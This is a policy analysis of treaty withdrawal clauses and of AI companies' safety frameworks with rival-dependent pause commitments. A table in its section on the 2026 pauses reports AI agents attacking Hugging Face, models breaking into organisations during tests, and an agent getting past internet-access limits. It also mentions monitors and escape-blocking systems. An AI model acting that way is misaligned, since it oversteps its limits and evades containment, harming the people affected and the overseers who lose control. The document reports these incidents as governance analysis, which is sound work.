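| "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" | The events must concern nuclear matters, so a trade dispute would not count |
| "have jeopardized" | The harm has already occurred, so a fear about the future is arguably too early |
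| "supreme interests" | The country's security or survival is at stake |
| "three months in advance" | The state stays bound while the others respond |
| "a statement of the extraordinary events" | The state gives reasons that others can dispute |

Most of this wording comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The NPT's drafters added the requirements that a departing state also notify the Security Council and describe the events behind its decision (Nielsen and Simpson 2004). The Council cannot reject a withdrawal under Article X. It can use its general powers to respond to a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto such action.

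Notice periods vary between treaties, and papers sometimes misreport them. Finke, for example, gives six months for the NPT. The treaty texts give these periods:

| Treaty | Grounds for leaving | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Extraordinary events | 3 months |
| NPT, 1968 | Extraordinary events | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 6 months |
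| Landmine convention, 1997 | Any, with a full explanation | 6 months, longer for a state at war |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Extraordinary events | 12 months, longer for a state at war |

### North Korea gives notice twice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted full inspections only in 1992. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the treaty, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but the agency's samples suggested it had separated more. In February 1993, the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal, citing an American–South Korean military exercise and the agency's alleged bias.

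The notice period then gave other states time to respond, roughly as its drafters had hoped. The Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, and American diplomats opened talks. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary. The following year, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and new power reactors.

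That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), North Korea argued that the part of the notice period it had served in 1993 still counted, so it did not need to give notice again.

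The date on which North Korea left, if it left at all, depends on what happens to a suspended notice:

| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| The clock stopped in 1993 and restarted in 2003 | North Korea left on 11 January 2003 |
| The suspension cancelled the first notice, and the 2003 announcement was a new one | It left on 10 April 2003 |
| The 2003 announcement was not a valid notice | It is still a party |

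The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but does not mention suspending one. The second reading seems the most sensible, because North Korea's reasons in 2003 included events since 1993 that the other parties had no time to respond to. But on that reading, the argument over the missing notice mattered for only three months.

The third reading has lasted longer because it rests partly on a broader objection, that a state should not escape the consequences of a breach by leaving. Article X makes no exception for states in breach. On 12 February 2003, the IAEA's board nevertheless declared North Korea in "further non-compliance" with its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which makes sense only if the agreement still applied. The NPT's parties issued no joint statement on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the Security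 Council's 2006 demand that North Korea retract its announcement did not settle the question either.

### What North Korea kept when it left

The NPT lets members build reactors and separate plutonium under inspection. In 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon and, as part of an agreement that year, stored them under IAEA seal. The rods contained roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several weapons. Once the inspectors had gone, North Korea needed only to move the rods to a separation plant it already had. It said in 2003 that it had finished separating the plutonium by the middle of that year, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

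An extra three months of notice would have made little difference. North Korea acquired the reactor, the plant and the fuel during its 17 years as a party, and it kept all three after it withdrew. The treaty delayed the final steps toward a weapon, but the earlier, slower steps were either lawful or hidden.

Governments have since tried to close this gap. In 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer left the NPT. But a supplier can reclaim only what it sold, and North Korea had built most of its plutonium complex itself. MIRI's draft AI treaty goes further by requiring a state to give up its chips before it leaves.

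### The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It was meant to preserve deterrence, because a country that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel free to attack first. Its withdrawal clause used the same test as the NPT's but required six months' notice.

The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left the treaty on 13 June 2002. It mainly cited efforts by other states and terrorists to obtain long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction. None of these actors belonged to the treaty, so the withdrawal resembles the case Finke has in mind for AI, in which members leave because an outsider is catching up. The treaty let the United States judge what counted as an extraordinary event, though critics could fairly object that a threat that had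 grown over many years was hardly one. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not seriously contest its legality.

The treaty constrained the United States until the country withdrew. In October 2001, the Pentagon postponed missile-defence tests that might have violated it. Workers had already begun clearing a site for interceptors at Fort Greely, Alaska, in August, four months before the United States gave notice. Construction of the silos started two days after the treaty ended, and the first interceptor went into its silo two years later. The early work saved some time, but the United States still had no working defence when it left.

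The United States and Russia also used the notice period to negotiate. In May 2002, they signed a new treaty that reduced their deployed nuclear warheads and let either side leave on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events. But the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia retaliated by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force.

Under the same wording, the United States left in an orderly way, while North Korea's exit led to a lasting dispute. The main difference was that the United States had largely kept to the limits and waited the full six months, whereas North Korea was already in breach and waited a day. The "extraordinary events" test seems to have restrained neither state.

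### Neighbours leaving the landmine convention together

The landmine convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines and requires members to destroy their stocks within four years of joining. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it because of the military threat from Russia, which had never joined. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also intended to leave.

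| Country | Notice in 2025 | Free of the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August | 20 February 2026 |

Five countries left within eight weeks mainly because they faced the same threat, rather than because each departure prompted the next. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all had watched Russia use mines in Ukraine. Acting together still helped, because each government could share the criticism with its neighbours, and because a mined border is less useful if an attacker can go round it through the country next door. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, so proximity did not make leaving inevitable.

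Under the convention, a departing member that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold when armies would be most tempted to break it. But the rule also gives a nervous government a reason to leave early. If Estonia had given notice only when it thought an attack was four months away, and the attack had come when expected, it would have had to fight the whole war without mines. Giving notice in peacetime avoids this risk, and the drawbacks are mainly diplomatic.

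Ukraine waited too long to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines. It was already at war when its president signed a withdrawal decree in June 2025, so a notice could not have taken effect until the war ended. In July, Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention. Several parties objected that the convention has no provision for suspension. Like North Korea in 1993, Ukraine relied on a step that its treaty did not provide for.

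None of the five departing states had a stockpile of mines ready to use. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines and had to arrange new production. This was a modest obstacle because mines are simple to make, but a member that had kept its mines in storage could have laid them the day its withdrawal took effect.

### How sanctions on Iran could return despite a veto

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal limited Iran's nuclear work, with some limits lasting 15 years or more. The UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which lifted most UN sanctions on Iran.

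The Americans and Europeans worried that they would be unable to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, because Russia or China could veto a new resolution. Snapback solved this by reversing the question put to the vote. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from a research group that follows the Council, describes the steps:

1. A participant in the deal complains that another is in "significant non-performance". A joint commission has up to 35 days to settle the matter.
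2. If the commission fails, the participant may notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return without a further decision.

A veto could therefore only help the complaining state. Even if 11 of the 15 members wanted to keep the sanctions lifted, Britain could bring them back by vetoing the resolution. The sanctions would also return without a veto if seven members declined to vote for the resolution, since it needs nine votes.

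Under this trigger, a state decided for itself whether a breach had occurred and whether to complain, as in a "supreme interests" clause. Once it complained, sanctions would return automatically unless the Council decided to stop them or the complaint was withdrawn.

Using snapback would probably end the deal it was meant to protect, because Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Snapback also restored all the old resolutions at once, so the penalty could not be adjusted to the size of the breach. Rosendorff and Milner's argument about excessive penalties applies here because the consequences of a complaint over a small breach would have been too severe to make it worthwhile.

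The resolution also did not settle whether a state that left the deal could still use snapback. The United States left in May 2018 and tried to trigger it in August 2020. In a letter published by the UN Security Council (2020), the United States argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding arrangement could not change that. Most Council members disagreed and the attempt failed. In 2025, Iran used a similar argument against Britain, France and Germany (the E3). In a letter to the EU's foreign policy chief, Iran (2025) claimed that the E3 had no standing to trigger snapback because they had not kept their own commitments.

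### Enrichment, stockpiles and breakout time

In nuclear practice, breakout time usually means the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include the months or longer needed to turn that uranium into a weapon.

Natural uranium contains about 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every seven of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Centrifuges enrich it by removing uranium-238. At the deal's limit of 3.67% uranium-235, about 184 of the 993 atoms are left. At 60%, fewer than five are left, and at the 90% typical of weapons, fewer than one. A country with uranium at 60% has therefore done almost all of the enrichment needed for a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* calls Iran's 60% uranium particularly concerning for that reason.

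| Date | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal, 2015 | 5% (20% until early 2014) | About 10,000 kg | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the deal's limits | 3.67% | 202.8 kg | About a year |
| November 2019 | 4.5% | 372.3 kg | Less than a year |
| May 2025 | 60% | 8,413.3 kg | Probably less than a week |
| November 2026 | Unknown | About 9,040 kg, unverified | No reliable estimate |

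The first two breakout figures come from the Obama administration, and the May 2025 figure comes from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The stockpile figures for 2019 and May 2025 come from the E3's *Letter dated 28 August 2025*, which triggered snapback. The letter gives them in kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, but they appear to be kilograms of uranium. The deal's limit was 300 kg of the gas, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. The E3 said Iran held more than 40 times the limit, and 8,413 kg is about 41 times 202.8 kg but 28 times 300 kg.

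The shorter breakout time also reduced how long other governments would have to respond if Iran gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT. If Iran had given notice under the deal's limits and kept to them until it left, other governments would have had three months of notice and then about a year of enrichment in which to respond. In May 2025, they would have had three months and a few days, and only if Iran had waited for the notice period to end.

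### Did the expiry date force the Europeans to act?

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and snapback would expire with it. The E3 sent their notification on 28 August. Iran had by then exceeded the deal's limits for six years, so the E3 had long had grounds to complain, and the breaches alone cannot explain the timing.

The E3's own letters cite the expiry, and one dated 8 August, reproduced in the UK government's *Iran nuclear* (2025), mentions the October date in its first sentence. The ministers wrote that they could not let the Council's decisions lapse without a new agreement, and set a deadline of the end of August. The deadline follows from the 30-day clock, since a notification by 31 August would restore the sanctions before Russia took over the Council's presidency on 1 October. By mid-September, it would have been too late to complete the process before the resolution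 expired.

The E3 also offered to extend the resolution, and snapback with it, if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. This offer is the best evidence that the deadline mattered, because it shows that the E3 were willing to leave the threat unused for longer as long as it did not expire. Until 2025, they could wait without losing their leverage, but with a few weeks left they needed an extension to keep it.

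Other events in 2025 explain why the two sides did not agree on an extension. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The location of Iran's most enriched uranium became unknown, and the E3's terms became harder for Iran to meet. An extension might have been possible without the strikes. The E3 would have had little reason to insist on an answer by August if there had been no expiry date, so the date probably determined when they acted, but it doesn't fully explain why diplomacy failed.

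Iran had its own reason to refuse an extension, which would have prolonged the threat of sanctions. Without one, the threat would end in October if the E3 backed down. A fixed end date can encourage one side to wait for it and the other to act before it. Finke's five-year cap could produce the same problem if the members' power to punish violations ended on the same day as the limits.

The E3's hurry also caused a legal dispute. If they had begun with a new complaint to the joint commission on 28 August, the two stages could have lasted until 1 November. They relied instead on a complaint they had made in January 2020. Russia argued that they had not completed the first stage, and its *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025) rejected the whole procedure.

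On 19 September, only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the measure failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the resolution by six months also failed, with four votes in favour. The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time on the night of 27–28 September. It was still the 27th in New York, so a United Nations briefing gives that date, while the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* gives the 28th.

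Ordinary Iranians also knew the deadline, and the rial fell to record lows in September as they expected sanctions to return. This resembles the flight from the Slovak crown in 1993, but buying dollars could not hasten the sanctions' return, which depended only on the E3's complaint and the Council's votes.

### What snapback changed, and what it did not

Nearly all the growth in Iran's stockpile came before snapback, so snapback cannot explain it. Iran kept to the deal's main limits for a year after the United States left in 2018, then exceeded them in steps as American sanctions reduced its oil income. The US exit therefore most likely started the growth, but later events also mattered. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, days after an attack on its plant at Natanz, while the Biden administration was negotiating a return to the deal.

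Iran had already stopped cooperating after the June strikes, so snapback did not cause the loss of inspections either, but it may have made them harder to restore. On 10 September 2025, the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume its work. Security Council Report notes that the agreement set no deadlines for Iran, so the E3 could not have checked its results before the 30-day snapback period ended. After the sanctions returned, Iran's foreign minister said the agreement no longer applied.

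The economic effect is hard to measure because the United States had already restored its own, harsher sanctions in 2018, and because it and Israel began a new war against Iran in February 2026.

The design failed most clearly in enforcement. The drafters had prevented a veto from blocking the return of the sanctions, but they left monitoring to ordinary Security Council votes, which can be vetoed. Russia and China maintain that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that the sanctions no longer exist. In September 2026, the United States proposed renewing the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026), 11 members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. The sanctions committee cannot work either, because the Council has not agreed on a chair for it.

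In November 2026, the IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency cannot verify 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) notes that the agency has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

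The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that were known to be operating, so Iran's breakout time may be much longer than it was in May 2025. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful without inspectors*. But any estimate now depends on assumptions about how much uranium survived and whether Iran has hidden centrifuges, as did an analysis described by Iran Watch (2025).

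Iran remains in the NPT. Members of its parliament have registered bills to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, but the foreign ministry says the government has not decided to do so. If Iran did give notice, it could cite the bombing of its nuclear sites, which fits the words of Article X at least as well as anything North Korea or the United States cited. But Iran may see little need to withdraw, since it already keeps inspectors away from the sites that matter most. Giving notice could also provoke another attack during the three-month notice period.

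## AI company pledges that loosen when a rival moves ahead

Several AI companies have published frameworks describing the dangers they test their models for and the safeguards they will apply. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks also cover what happens if a competitor is less careful. These provisions are the closest thing the AI field has to working exit triggers, since treaties limiting frontier AI exist only as drafts.

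The pledges are voluntary and mostly unilateral. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether its conditions have been met, and can change the text. Anthropic's board can approve a new version at any time, and the company only has to publish it by the day it takes effect, whereas a state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice.

### OpenAI's permission to adjust its safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company manages the most serious risks from its models. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a version with a clause about rivals. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to do four things if it uses the clause:

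- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
- publicly acknowledge the change in its requirements
- check that the change would not add much to the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

This is an escape clause with a discretionary trigger, and OpenAI judges every step itself. The main penalty for using it is the public acknowledgement, which is similar to the penalty Rosendorff and Milner thought an escape clause needs. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made such an acknowledgement, so it probably hasn't used the clause. In 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

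The promise about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one company has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the danger. Each later company can then make the same argument about its own model.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that it might not adopt some measures unless other developers adopted similar ones. In a framework published the same month, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a danger that rivals' models already posed might not count.

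### Anthropic's promise to pause while it is ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment depended on competitors only in a footnote, which said Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another leading developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced that commitment with several that depend on competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in mid-November, keeps them in an appendix.

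The strongest of these commitments apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses a threshold for automating AI research:

| Position of Anthropic's competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Some have one or soon will, and all of them can make strong safety arguments | To delay until it matches their overall level of protection |
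| Some have one or soon will, and at least one of them cannot make such arguments | No promise to delay |

Anthropic promises least in the situation it fears most, which is described in the last row. A single careless competitor is enough to loosen its commitments, just as Japan alone could raise the gun limit for every signatory of the 1936 naval treaty. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing even when the commitments don't require it.

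Uncertainty also makes a pause less likely. In the first case, a pause requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Anthropic could rarely be sure of this because companies keep their research secret.

Anthropic's policy doesn't say how large a lead must be to count as significant, and pausing shrinks the lead that the duty to pause depends on. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, considers any lead under two months insignificant, and pauses. If its competitors continue at their old pace, the duty to pause ends after four months, even if the safety work needs eight.

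The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, if their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. When Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and uses such an argument, its published risk report must cover:

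- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected the decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic can redact parts of the report but must disclose that it has done so. If the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version.

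### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.9

Version 3.4 notes that the feared situation, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Since then, Anthropic has moved closer to the conditions for a pause.

A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, growth that would normally be ninefold in a year becomes 81-fold.

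On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research and the assessment concerns a single model. The filing does not name the future models or give a date, so it is unclear whether a highly capable model is "imminent", as the pause commitment requires.

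Outside evidence does not settle the matter either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed the threshold, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

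METR also studied progress up to October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The range extends well below and well above the threshold. Somebody still has to choose which end of it to believe, even though a numerical trigger was supposed to leave less room for judgement.

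Outsiders also can't check that choice. Investors in American money market funds, by contrast, could see their fund's distance from the 30% threshold every day. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had also revised the definition of its own threshold in April and July.

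Anthropic probably lacks the lead that would oblige it to pause, even if it has a highly capable model coming. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In the November filing, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

### Would stopping alone make things worse?

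Anthropic defends its conditions as a response to a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the rest of the industry.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. The November declaration fits this explanation, since Anthropic made it after the consequences of crossing had become less severe. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Securities law may therefore explain the declaration better than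 the new policy does.

Critics reply that rewriting the policy was itself harmful. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for admitting the change openly but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He expects this to make later coordination harder between companies and with governments. He calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it too.

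Clauses of this kind also let companies cite one another as a reason to weaken their safeguards. Suppose three companies each promise strong safeguards unless a rival releases a dangerous model without them. If one does so, the second can cite the first, and the third can cite both. If the first company later considers restoring its safeguards, it can cite the other two as a reason not to. All three then have weaker safeguards, though only the first broke its promise.

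OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless rival would limit this decline, though it sets no fixed minimum. Anthropic has also committed to respond when a competitor is safer. If the competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

A promise to pause only when ahead also gives a company a reason to get ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, but he accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's effort to lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If so, Anthropic's efforts to create the conditions for a safe pause make those conditions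 less likely.

The companies' argument would be convincing if competitors did continue at full speed. No company has tested this with a long, public pause in training, but OpenAI and Anthropic tried shorter ones in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the pauses the companies announced in August. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* covers Anthropic's delay in November.

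| Announced | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August | Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests |
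| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training had got past limits on internet access |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The August and September pauses followed failures in the companies' own systems, but Anthropic described the November delay as a proactive step to meet a higher safety standard. Neither company cited its clause about rivals as a reason for these decisions.

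OpenAI also introduced an automatic trigger for later incidents. According to Fortune (2026), its new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model and automatically pause the activity if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and ends the task. These triggers depend on what a company's own model does, so a competitor can't set them off or prevent them.

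The conditions for resuming training are much less definite. OpenAI said it would restart when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic planned to begin in January, but would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress. Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic's October prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the company probably didn't invent the delay, but outsiders still can't measure it.

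These pauses show that companies will stop some work without waiting for rivals to do the same. They are weaker evidence about long pauses, which are the subject of Anthropic's argument. The delays lasted weeks, and the companies kept selling existing models and releasing new ones. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November while delaying the training of its next model.

Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a considerable competitive loss, although research can continue while a release is delayed.

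### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated global pause or slowdown in AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University, the proposal would apply only if laboratories in several countries suspended work together, with effective verification. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that some rival would always refuse.

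On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic committed unilaterally to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The remaining steps required others to take part, first through coordination among companies in democratic countries and eventually through an understanding with China.

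Companies that agree to slow their products risk breaking competition law, so Amodei suggested limited antitrust exemptions for safety. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he also suggested checkpoints that would require evidence of particular safety properties before a model that had reached a given capability could advance. Passing a checkpoint would depend on the model, so a company could not advance merely because a competitor had caught up.

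The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Until the others have agreed on terms, a company gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These measures concern how companies supervise themselves, and none sets a pace of development or a condition for changing it. The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could stop following it without an exit clause.

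By November, Amodei wanted legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his view that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. He preferred capability thresholds to a compute cap, but gave no values for the thresholds.

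Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own, as an experiment. The difference between 14 days and 60 or more gives a rough idea of how much further Anthropic would go if its competitors had to do the same, though it may also reflect caution about an untested rule. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the shorter wait hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more model generations would come between the start of full self-improvement and the dangerous levels of capability he fears. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days.

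## What could be moved or stockpiled before an AI trigger is met

A developer who expects a compute cap to loosen or a new limit to take effect can prepare in several ways, some much faster than others. The table gives rough judgements, except for the construction times, which come from Finke.

| Asset | Time to move or build up | Who can see it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Minutes to hours | Almost nobody | No |
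| Rented computing | Days, if there is spare capacity | The data centre, perhaps its government | Yes, the supplier can cut it off |
| Chips | Weeks to ship, longer to order | Makers and customs, unless smuggled | Yes, if inspectors find them |
| Staff | Weeks to months | Employers and colleagues | Partly, but people keep what they know |
| Data centres | 4 to 12 months at the fastest | Satellites and power companies | They can be shut, but not moved |
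| Investment | A day for shares, years for construction | Markets and shareholders | Not once builders have spent it |

Weights come closest to money in how fast they can be moved. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 13 minutes. Each withdrawal from a Greek bank left less for the other depositors, but copying weights doesn't reduce what others have. Chips are the asset most likely to produce something like a run, because supplies can be limited, and when one firm buys early, others have reason to hurry. The best evidence of how firms behave when they expect to lose access to chips comes from American export controls.

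### Chinese purchases before the rules of 2023 and 2025

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold Chinese firms the A800, a slower chip that met the rules. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024, partly because they feared a wider ban. In October 2023, the United States tightened the rules to cover the A800. The next month, Tencent's president told investors that the company had enough chips in stock to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations.

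Tencent had clearly built a stockpile, but the size of the orders doesn't show how much of the buying was precautionary, because ChatGPT had appeared less than a year earlier and large technology companies everywhere wanted chips. A better test is whether Chinese buyers took a growing share of Nvidia's sales before the rules changed. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and the other affected markets had consistently made up 20–25% of its data-centre revenue over the past few quarters, so Chinese purchases had grown about as fast as everyone else's. But Nvidia could not meet demand that year, so Chinese firms may have wanted a larger share than it could deliver.

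The figures for 2025 suggest more of a rush. On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, another slowed-down chip. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first ten weeks of its financial quarter, or about $450 million a week. Its sales of all products in China had averaged about $330 million a week in the previous financial year. Fear of a ban may explain some of the increase, but so may the boom in Chinese AI that DeepSeek set off when it released its R1 model in January.

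Buying early can also waste money. The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Companies had four months to comply, the same as Finke's notice period. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls, then announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Anyone who had bought extra chips because of the rule had not needed to.

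ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that in September 2025 China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips.

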